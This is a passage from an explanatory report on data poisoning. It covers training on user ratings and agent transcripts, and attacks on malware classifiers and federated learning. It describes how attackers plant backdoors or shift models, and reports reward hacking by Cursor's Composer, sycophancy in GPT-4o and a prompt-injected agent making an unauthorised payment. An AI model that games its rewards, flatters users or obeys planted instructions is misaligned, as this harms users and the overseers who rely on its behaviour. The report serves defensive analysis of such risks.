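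Claims about Pravda's effect on training therefore still go further than the evidence supports. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, uses the network as one of four main examples but says only that its material "may later be scraped into LLM training data". Developers can also exclude this material from training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of the multilingual model of that name removed the network's domains and knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda this way. Blocking the domains won't catch claims that have spread to other sites, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network as a source.

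The evidence is better for state media in general. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues from six studies that governments already influence models through the news outlets they control. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated text in multilingual training corpora, and further training on such text made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

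The training experiment shows that such text can change a model, though the researchers chose which text to include. The comparison between languages tested commercial models, but Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state control. These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the co-authors, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, so the text evidently still reaches them. Most of these outlets write for human readers, so their influence on models is a side effect of propaganda and falls outside the usual definition of poisoning. Their influence still shows that outsiders can affect a model whose training data they have never seen.

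Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the share of state media in FineWeb, a large open collection of filtered web text. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The portion of that state media from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Some of the rise depends on how the researchers classified Voice of America and its sister stations, but with labels from 2022 it still rose from 33% to 82%. They attribute the recent jump mainly to independent publishers now blocking crawlers, while most controlled outlets still allow them. A company with a private crawl faces the same blocks, though it can pay those publishers for their archives.

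Dilution protects a model much less in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined, and government-controlled outlets alone supplied about a tenth of the pages. A company that trains a model on Uyghur web text can't rely on the rest of the corpus to dilute the influence of these sources.

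## Models that keep learning from user ratings and choices

Someone who plants text on the web can't be sure that a crawler will collect it and a filter will keep it. There is less uncertainty when a company trains its model on its own users' reactions, because users supply that data directly. Online learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model with data from its recent use. Much of this data consists of user signals, which are ratings, acceptances, rejections and similar reactions that the company turns into training targets.

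Even when a product's training dataset is completely closed, anyone with an ordinary account may be able to add to it. When a customer presses a thumbs-up button, the company may store the prompt, the model's answer and the rating as one training example, and the customer supplied both the prompt and the rating. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of feedback channels as a kind of "live data poisoning".

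### Spam filters retrained on incoming mail

The earlier example of a firm that floods a customer's mailbox with its rival's name comes from a 2008 paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. In their experiments, the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter was always trained to treat these messages as spam.

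SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail. Leaving out a smoothing step, the score is

```
score = H·s / (H·s + S·h)
```

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 points to spam. The attack consists of sending messages full of words that the victim's legitimate mail is likely to contain.

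Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.52. A rarer word that appears in 10 legitimate messages and one spam message also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 messages raise it to 0.91. (The word counts are invented, but 101 messages is the number the researchers used for a 1% attack.)

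An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by using 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. The attacker needed to know only the language of the victim's mail. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings, so some knowledge of how people write helped.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when the attacker sent 2% of the messages, those messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attack was meant to make the filter useless, and that took a large share of the text.

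An attacker who wanted to block one particular email could send much shorter messages. Against a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack emails changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails, even though the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each. The researchers tried a defence that measures how much each incoming message harms a small test filter. It caught every dictionary email in a preliminary test without flagging any ordinary spam, but it couldn't recognise emails aimed at one future message, because their effect might not show up on the mail the organisation already had.

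### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. Its Twitter profile read "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets", according to the Eticas Foundation. In less than a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*.

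Tay is usually described as an example of poisoning in practice, including by Cinà and colleagues. Microsoft's own account is less specific. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability", but as The Next Web (2016) noted, it didn't say what the vulnerability was. Its first statement said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

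Users clearly caused Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, but it is not publicly known whether their messages changed the model's parameters, went into a store of phrases that Tay reused, or merely prompted it to repeat what someone had just written. Only the first would be data poisoning in the sense of changing a trained model, though a store of reusable phrases could have had much the same effect on other users. Commentators noticed that Tay gave almost identical replies about one controversy, which suggests that Microsoft had written or edited some of them. Tay is poor evidence about how online learning fails, though it does show how quickly hostile users will gather around a product that advertises that it learns from them.

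### Cursor's update cycle

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has published much more about how its products learn. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept and reject. In September 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

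The training method is a form of reinforcement learning that requires fresh data. In outline, the update is

```
parameter change ∝ average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)
```

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did (showed a particular suggestion, or nothing), π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to doing that, and R is the reward. The second factor is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to put each new version in front of users before it can take the next step.

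In this formula, the user writes the code s and sets the reward R by accepting or rejecting the suggestion a, which the model chooses. A user who wants to promote a bad suggestion therefore can't type it into the dataset, and has to either wait for the model to offer it or write code that makes the model likely to offer it.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In each cycle, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

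These tests protect against a drop in overall quality, but they would be less likely to catch a change that affects only code using one obscure library, unless a test happened to cover it.

Cursor has reported two cases in which its reward produced unwanted behaviour without any attack. In the first, the company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so training favoured issuing such commands on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. In the second, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Monitoring is well suited to catching a change in how often the agent edits code, because the change shows up across the whole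 product. A few people promoting one suggestion would be much harder to detect this way.

### How many acceptances it would take

Jain explains the reward for Cursor Tab with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
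```

so the model should show a suggestion only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. The actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things. What follows is an illustration based on the simple version, not an estimate for the product.

Suppose honest users accept a certain insecure line of code 20% of the time. Showing it then gives an average reward of −0.05, so the model should learn to withhold it. If a share a of the people shown the line always accept it, the overall acceptance rate is a + 0.2(1 − a). When a is 6.25%, this rate reaches 25% and the average reward is zero. With a slightly larger share, training begins to favour the line.

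| Acceptance rate among honest users | Share who must always accept | Extra acceptances per 1,000 honest showings |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 20% | 6.25% | 67 |
| 10% | 16.7% | 200 |
| 0% | 25% | 333 |

The required share is the same however many people use the product, but the required number of acceptances rises with how often honest users see the suggestion. If they see it 1.5 million times between updates, an attacker needs 100,000 extra acceptances to break even. If the line appears only in code for an obscure library and honest users see it 150 times, the attacker needs ten, which a few accounts could supply. Rare words in the spam filter were easier to shift for the same reason.

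A real model would be harder to influence than this suggests. A neural network doesn't keep a separate tally for each library, so honest feedback on similar code also affects what it suggests. Jackson and colleagues say that user feedback on Composer is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress, so ten acceptances could easily be lost in the noise. Once the model stops showing a suggestion, nobody can accept it. If the extra acceptances stop, honest users keep rejecting the suggestion, and training again makes the model less likely to show it. This wouldn't happen with a backdoor whose trigger honest users never type.

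Jackson and colleagues also say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. A model that learns from one company's programmers has fewer honest users to outweigh a hostile one, though the company knows who its programmers are. For both tailored and general models, the risk depends heavily on how much influence the service allows each account.

### What other companies do

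Jain called Cursor's approach unusual, saying that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people for labels, and release a new model only every few months. Published accounts from Meta and OpenAI support the claim about how often models are released, but both companies have also trained on reactions from ordinary users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of which it released to the public between July 2024 and April 2025. Meta tried several user signals and settled on whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It used these two signals to help choose training examples. Preferences from trained annotators remained the main reward because user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering.

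No single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. The cap was meant to keep the data varied, but since users can create characters, it would also limit someone who made one and flooded it with conversations.

Another Meta project relied on users more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. This made a message with a heart over a hundred times as likely to be in that data as one without. Oversampling is a sensible way to learn from a rare signal, but it also lets a user, with one tap, greatly increase an exchange's chances of entering the training data.

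Han and colleagues knew that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial". They tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this made little difference, and they left adversarial examples in, relying on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to counteract them. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts from users received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Training too hard for hearts also made the model add affectionate farewells, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

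The table compares the published accounts. The companies may have changed their methods since.

| Product | User signal | What the company does with it | Pace of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Uses it directly as a reward | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Responses to the agent's work | Converts them into rewards | As often as every five hours |
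| Meta's AI characters, 2024–25 | Continuing the chat, thumbs-up | Helps select training examples | Eight public versions in about nine months |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Added it as one of several rewards in April 2025 | Five major updates in about a year |

A slower pace doesn't remove write access, and an attacker with months between updates has longer to accumulate ratings.

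### Changing a model with prompts and ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether user ratings are safe to train on, as a company might reasonably assume because users can only choose among things the model already says. The attacker controls only the prompts and the ratings. They use prompts that lead the model to state a falsehood some of the time, then rate those responses up and the accurate ones down.

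The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on another model of the same size. They trained on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. For comparison, they also tested a more powerful attacker with direct access to the data, who could write the responses too.

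They then asked the models about an invented animal without using the attack prompts. On questions with two possible answers, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. The attacker with direct access raised this to 97%. The attacker limited to prompts and ratings raised it to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so such a test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

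The difference was much larger when the models answered in their own words. With direct access, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of answers. With prompts and ratings alone, claims about the invented animal and false financial news had no lasting effect on open answers in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. Preventing users from writing the responses therefore gave substantial protection against this kind of false claim, which supports the case for closed data.

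It gave less protection when the attacker wanted the model to do something it could already do. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model omitted a standard security check in 60% of its open answers to coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making an existing habit more common is easier than introducing a new belief that contradicts what the model has learned. If so, coding assistants are more vulnerable to poisoning than the results for false facts imply, since insecure habits are common in the code that models learn from.

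The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. In the experiments on financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a measurable effect on two-answer questions, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when 10,000 clean examples diluted them. But the original model chose it 34% of the time, so the attack roughly doubled an already common error.

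The training method also made a difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from individual up or down ratings. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers where one is preferred. With DPO, the model gave the false answer in about 11% of two-answer questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51%.

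*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In that study, 10% of the preference pairs rewarded a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rate the poisoned answer above the alternative, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write the preferred answer. This may explain why the attack by Hillel and colleagues did so much better on two-answer questions, which test that kind of preference.

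DPO isn't reliably resistant, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the preference data changed the answers of a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and the effect persisted through five passes over the data. In both 2026 studies, the poisoned pairs were added directly to the training data, which requires more access than a user has.

*LLM Hypnosis* also used a simulated pipeline, in which the researchers assembled the logs themselves and trained on all of them. A company might use only a small sample of its rated conversations, discard prompts that look contrived, or notice that one account is behind hundreds of similar ratings. Poisoned ratings made up 10% of the main dataset, far more than one person could contribute to a popular chatbot, although the diluted runs suggest that the proportion may matter less than it seems. The paper claims that a single user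 can cause lasting changes for everyone, but it shows only that a few hundred ratings could do so if they reached the training data of a small model. It leaves open whether one user's ratings would reach the training data of a commercial service.

A company can't solve the problem just by removing deliberate attackers, because some genuine users also reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. That user probably wasn't trying to influence future training, but a program that turned the praise into a reward would have reinforced those answers.

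### When ordinary ratings changed ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably contributed to the problem.

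OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, said the update was the first in which the company added a reward based on user ratings. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he is quoted as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

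Nobody has suggested that this was an attack. The ratings came from a very large number of people who, as far as anyone knows, were just rating the answers they liked. A small group would have had far less influence on the average, and OpenAI can't say how much the ratings contributed to the change. The episode is good evidence that user signals can help change a commercial model's behaviour for everyone, but weak evidence that an outsider could steer those signals.

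OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users liked it. Such a trial is a poor check on training from ratings because it measures the same sort of approval that the training has just optimised. It would also be a poor check for poisoning if hostile accounts contributed to the training ratings and took part in the trial.

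OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It could do this easily because it had a recent version that it knew was better. A company that updates its model every two hours would have released 36 versions in three days, and would have to work out which was the last good one before restoring it.

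## Training data collected from deployed systems

Besides ratings, a deployed product collects the material people are working on, including their questions and code, the files they open and the pages an agent reads for them. People who have never used the product wrote much of this material. For instance, the publisher of a software library has text in every project that includes the library, and an assistant working on one of those projects may send that text to the company.

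### The path of one record

Suppose a programmer with a personal account asks an AI assistant to fix a bug. The project contains a library written by a stranger, and the assistant reads one of its files before suggesting a change. The assistant's provider stores the session. Months later, a program searches millions of stored sessions for examples to train the next model on.

| Stage | What an outsider can influence | Where the company can stop it |
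|---|---|---|
| Collection | The library file, and anything else the assistant reads | Record only the user's words and the assistant's answers |
| Storage | Whether the company keeps the session, if the outsider owns the account | Discard accounts that look automated, and note where each passage came from |
| Selection | Which sessions look useful | Limit how much one account, project or website can supply |
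| Labelling | The label, if it comes from the user or from software the outsider can fool | Have staff or a trusted program assign it |
| Training | Nothing further | Test the new version and keep the old one |

How the company selects sessions for training probably makes the most difference. If it keeps one session in 1,000 at random, an attacker who needs 250 examples in the training data has to produce about 250,000 sessions. But if the company looks for sessions involving an obscure library because its current model handles that library badly, it may keep most of them, so a few hundred could be enough.

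Zhang and colleagues include two such threats in their category of live data poisoning. A running system may take in poisoned content, or an attacker may tamper with telemetry, the records software sends back about its own operation.

### Conversations and code

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly allowed it, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Wheeler calls the new system opt-out because Anthropic may use the data unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise.

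Most other large assistants also train on consumer conversations by default, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. GitHub extended the practice to its coding assistant, Copilot, from 24 April 2026, as announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The table draws on Engadget's article, GitHub's announcements, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and, for Gemini, UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*.

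| Product | Choice for personal users | Data the company may train on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Can turn training off | Whole conversations, coding sessions and data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser |
| ChatGPT and Codex | On by default, can opt out | Conversations and coding tasks, with a separate control for full coding environments |
| GitHub Copilot | On by default, can opt out | Prompts, suggestions, code near the cursor, file names and repository structure |
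| Gemini | On by default, can opt out | Prompts, answers, uploaded files, tool calls and information from connected apps |
| Grok | On by default, can opt out | Conversations and public posts on X |
| Meta AI | No opt-out in the US; people in the UK and EU can object | Conversations |

Business customers are mostly exempt from having their data used for training. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or API by default, GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial services. A company might also train on much less data than its terms allow.

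Opt-outs protect users' privacy but don't keep out an attacker, who can open a personal account and leave training on. Opt-outs may also help the attacker slightly by removing honest users' data. If an attacker plants 100 sessions among a million and 80% of honest users opt out, the poisoned share of the data rises from 0.01% to 0.05%.

A user who has opted out of training can still send a conversation to the company by rating an answer. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including anything the user pasted into it. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation and removes the user's ID before using the feedback. Removing the ID helps protect privacy, but it could hide that one account sent hundreds of similar conversations, unless Anthropic checks for that first.

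Both companies also try to reduce the personal information in their training data, but a filter designed to remove names and addresses would not remove false claims or insecure code.

Copilot's terms show how text by strangers can get into a private collection of code. GitHub may train on code from private repositories that Copilot processes while someone is working, though it says it doesn't train on those repositories "at rest" (in storage). The processed code can include public libraries that strangers contribute to. GitHub began with data from Microsoft employees, which it says increased how often programmers accepted suggestions in several languages. Employees are a safer source than anonymous free accounts, but their projects also contain outside libraries.

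Web publishers may have a similar route into Google's data through their visitors, as well as through a crawler. BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* reports that the search history Google can use for training includes "info from sites you visit with Search services", but doesn't specify how much of a page's text the history contains. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* announces a setting that lets users keep their history but refuse its use in training.

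### What an agent reads

An agent's transcript begins with the user's instruction, u, and then alternates between observations and actions. An observation, o, might be a web page, a file or the output of a command. An action, a, is what the agent does next. In the simplest way of training on transcripts, the company picks sessions that went well and makes the agent's actions in them more likely, by minimising

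```
−[ log π(a₁ | u, o₁) + log π(a₂ | u, o₁, a₁, o₂) + … ]
```

where π is the probability the model gives to each action after everything that came before it.

Outsiders write many of the agent's observations, such as web pages. If the company trains the model to predict observations as well as actions, the model learns directly from a planted web page, as it would in pretraining. If the company trains only on the actions, as in the formula, the page affects training only through what it leads the agent to do.

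Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden text on the page saying that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and telling the agent to pay it. If the agent obeys, this is prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over a session using instructions hidden in outside material. It becomes data poisoning only if the company keeps the transcript and trains the next model to imitate the payment.

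A selection program that checks only whether the summary was good could let that happen, because it would count the session as a success. Checking for unauthorised payments would catch this example, but a page that leads coding agents to install one particular package would be harder to catch, because installing packages is a normal part of their work.

The formula also suggests a limit on the damage, since a model that learns to take the action after reading a page of that kind won't necessarily take it elsewhere. But in experiments by Hillel and colleagues, some behaviour learned from leading prompts did carry over to questions without them.

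The content a company excludes from its transcripts affects security. Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. This keeps out many documents that other people can edit. The policy on web pages is less clear. Anthropic includes "data collected when using Claude for Chrome" but does not specify there whether this covers the full text of the pages.

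Hu and colleagues created their agent backdoor by putting poisoned documents directly into the pretraining data. By contrast, an attacker who relies on transcripts has to get agents to visit a page, act on it and produce sessions that the company selects for training, and could fail at any of these steps.

Companies can avoid training on customers' sessions by having agents practise in isolated environments. The isolation can be imperfect, as it was in 2026 when a training run at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot, but that incident does not show that anyone poisoned the model.

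### Files submitted to malware classifiers

Security companies were training models on strangers' files before chatbots became popular. A malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled examples to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones reliably. Companies get many of these examples from threat feeds, services that accept suspicious files from anyone and label each one by running several antivirus programs on it.

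An attacker can submit files to these services but can't choose the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that doesn't require control over the labels. The attacker adds an unusual combination of properties, called a watermark, to harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the watermark with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same watermark to malware so that the classifier will label it harmless too.

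The experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. The table gives results for a classifier based on decision trees. The last column counts only malware that the classifier recognised when trained without poisoned data.

| Attacker's position | Poison share | Watermarked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and data, can set any feature | 1% | Under 3% |
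| Can query the model, can change only 17 features | 1% | 45% |
| Uses a stand-in model, can change only 17 features | 1% | 55% |
| As above, with only 20% of the training data | 1% | About 89% |
| As above, with only 20% of the training data | 4% | About 60% |

The 17 features are the ones the researchers could change in real programs without much risk of breaking them. Even so, only 61–66% of the watermarked malware kept working. The attacker in the last two rows also used a stealthier watermark, so the lack of data doesn't explain the whole difference from the row above them.

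When the researchers withheld 80% of the training data and changed nothing else, the attack's success rate changed by only about four percentage points, so hiding the data gave little protection by itself. But this attacker still had 120,000 examples from the company's actual training set, which is more than an attacker should have when the data is closed. Having to use a stand-in model and keep programs working seems to have hindered attackers much more than the missing data did.

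The attack also worked on PDFs and Android apps. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a PDF classifier caught 21% of watermarked malicious files on average. With 2% poisoned, an Android app classifier caught 43%.

The attacker needed a considerable share of the data in all these tests. One percent of a commercial dataset of 10 million files would be 100,000. Severi and colleagues varied the share within datasets of fixed size, so they can't tell whether the same 6,000 files would work in a much larger collection. Their attacker also had to know which features the classifier uses. The results make poisoning through threat feeds plausible, but the researchers poisoned public datasets rather than a security company's feed.

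Attackers who could change only the 17 features also had to choose between a stronger attack and one that was harder to detect. When the watermark was unusual, one detection method removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 clean ones. When the watermark resembled common harmless software, the same method found only 204 of the 6,000. But the decision-tree classifier still caught 83% of malware with that watermark, compared with 56–59% for the more conspicuous versions.

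### Vehicles and other sensors

An outsider can alter sensor data by changing what the sensor records, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. For the sticker to reach the training set, a passing car has to record the sign, and the car's maker has to upload that recording and choose it for training. Labelling can still defeat the attack, because a person who sees a stop sign with a sticker on it will probably label it a stop sign, which would teach the model to ignore the sticker.

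The well-known stop-sign backdoor avoided this problem because the attacker could edit the training files. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* describes how the attacker added the stickers to the training images digitally. An attacker of this kind also changes the labels, whereas someone on the street can't edit either the images or the labels. Cinà and colleagues found that few backdoor studies had tested their triggers under physical conditions, which is easier than getting a poisoned recording into a manufacturer's dataset.

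Some sensors produce more data than people can label, and automatic labelling would give the outsider a better chance. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, give the example of network monitoring, where a single connection can carry 1.5 million packets a second. Labelling tools in that field can be wrong almost 100% of the time for some applications. These were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who knew what confused the software could try to cause them.

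Paleyes and colleagues also point out that systems learning in the real world can't safely try everything, so their data contains few dangerous situations. Simulations can partly fill this gap for self-driving cars, but a car trained in simulation may fail on the road because of small differences from reality. A few planted recordings would probably have the most influence on how a car handles these rare situations, because little other data covers them. A company that searches its recordings for rare events will also be more likely to select the planted ones. A buyer should therefore ask what events make a vehicle upload a recording, and whether anyone could stage them.

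### Devices that send model updates

Some companies train on their users' data without collecting it. In federated learning, the company sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The company then calculates

```
new parameters = old parameters + η × average of the updates
```

where η sets the size of the step. Google has used this method for word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Even the company can't read the training data, so its staff can't check the examples or labels.

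Some of the best evidence that poisoning is hard in practice comes from research on deployed systems. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier papers assumed attackers controlled far too many devices. Leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of devices were compromised, which is as many as 250 million phones for an app with Gboard's roughly one billion installations.

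One paper puts the realistic upper limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who can only change the data on them, and at 0.01% for an attacker who breaks into them and can send any update. Out of a billion phones, that is a million and 100,000 respectively. At the paper's estimate of about $25 each, buying 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of engineers to maintain the attack. The estimates come from published surveys and discussions with experts, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The limits also depend on the company being able to prevent one attacker from posing as millions of devices.

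The researchers then simulated attacks meant to make a model less accurate overall. With plain averaging and 0.1% of devices holding deliberately mislabelled data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. When 0.01% of devices sent manipulated updates, accuracy fell to 82.9% on photographs and 76.4% on shopping records. For a third dataset, of handwriting, the paper gives the loss from manipulated updates as 10 percentage points in its introduction but about two in its results section.

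Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as "highly robust", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of nine points on shopping records. The protection comes mostly from chance, because a manipulated update does nothing unless the company selects that device. The simulations selected 25 to 50 devices per round. With 50 devices and 0.01% compromised, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. The researchers say that real systems may select up to 5,000 devices. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. They acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack.

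Norm-bounding, a simple defence, solves most of this problem. The company sets a maximum size, τ, for updates and scales down any that exceed it, so one device among 5,000 can move the average by at most τ/5,000. With norm-bounding, or either of two more complicated defences, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point at the realistic limits. In most tests this held even when 1% of devices were compromised. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices sending manipulated updates, norm-bounding still kept the loss of accuracy below five percentage points.

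Limiting how much data each device can train on also worked. On photographs and handwriting, mislabelled data had a negligible effect if no more than 1% of devices were compromised, even when each held 1,000 times the average amount of data. Yet according to the paper, companies used only plain averaging, so in 2021 a buyer couldn't assume that a product had either protection. A company that gathers its users' records in one place can apply the same idea by limiting how much each account contributes.

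Federated learning among hospitals or banks involves at most about a hundred participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned customer data had no effect in this setting, even when the server simply averaged the participants' updates. They didn't test manipulated updates in this setting because they thought it unlikely that an attacker could break into such an organisation and stay there throughout training.

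These results support the case that closed data protects against attacks meant to make a model worse in general. Halder and colleagues also found that this kind of damage shrinks as the share of poisoned data falls. But Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left out backdoor attacks, which may need far fewer poisoned examples.

Researchers disagreed about backdoors even before this paper. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* raised the question, and *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* answered it in 2020. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) argues that attackers can create better backdoors by anticipating other users. A company that relies on norm-bounding should therefore test it separately against backdoors.

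## Screening data, and what the lack of reported cases shows

Even if outsiders can plant data in a company's sources, the company may still remove it, and the case for closed data assumes that it will. The table lists the main ways of screening data, roughly in the order companies apply them. None covers every source and every kind of attack, so a buyer should ask which ones protect the sources used to train a particular model.

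| Control | Sources it protects | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where each item came from | All | Record-keeping, and lost data if the company drops items of unknown origin | Poison from a source the company trusts |
| Checking content hashes | Downloaded datasets, vendors' files | Loses files that changed for harmless reasons | Poison that was there before anyone computed the hash |
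| Varying copying times | Wikipedia and similar sites | Slower copies | Edits that no moderator notices |
| Handling comments separately | Web pages with comment sections | Loses useful discussion | Text that the site's owner publishes |
| Comparing page versions | Web pages the crawler revisits | Repeated crawls, many false alarms | Poison that was there on the first visit |
| Limiting each account's influence | User data, labels | Uses less data from the most active people | Attackers with many accounts |
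| Waiting before using data | Web text, user data | Staler data | Poison that nobody spots in the meantime |
| Testing before release | All | Time and computing power | Behaviour that no test happens to trigger |
| Restoring an older version | All | Storing old models and their data | Poison that the older version also learned |

### Records of origin

Several other controls depend on recording where each item came from, although doing so doesn't itself remove any poison. If a company learns in June that somebody flooded a forum with planted posts in March, it needs records of which documents came from that forum, and when, to delete them.

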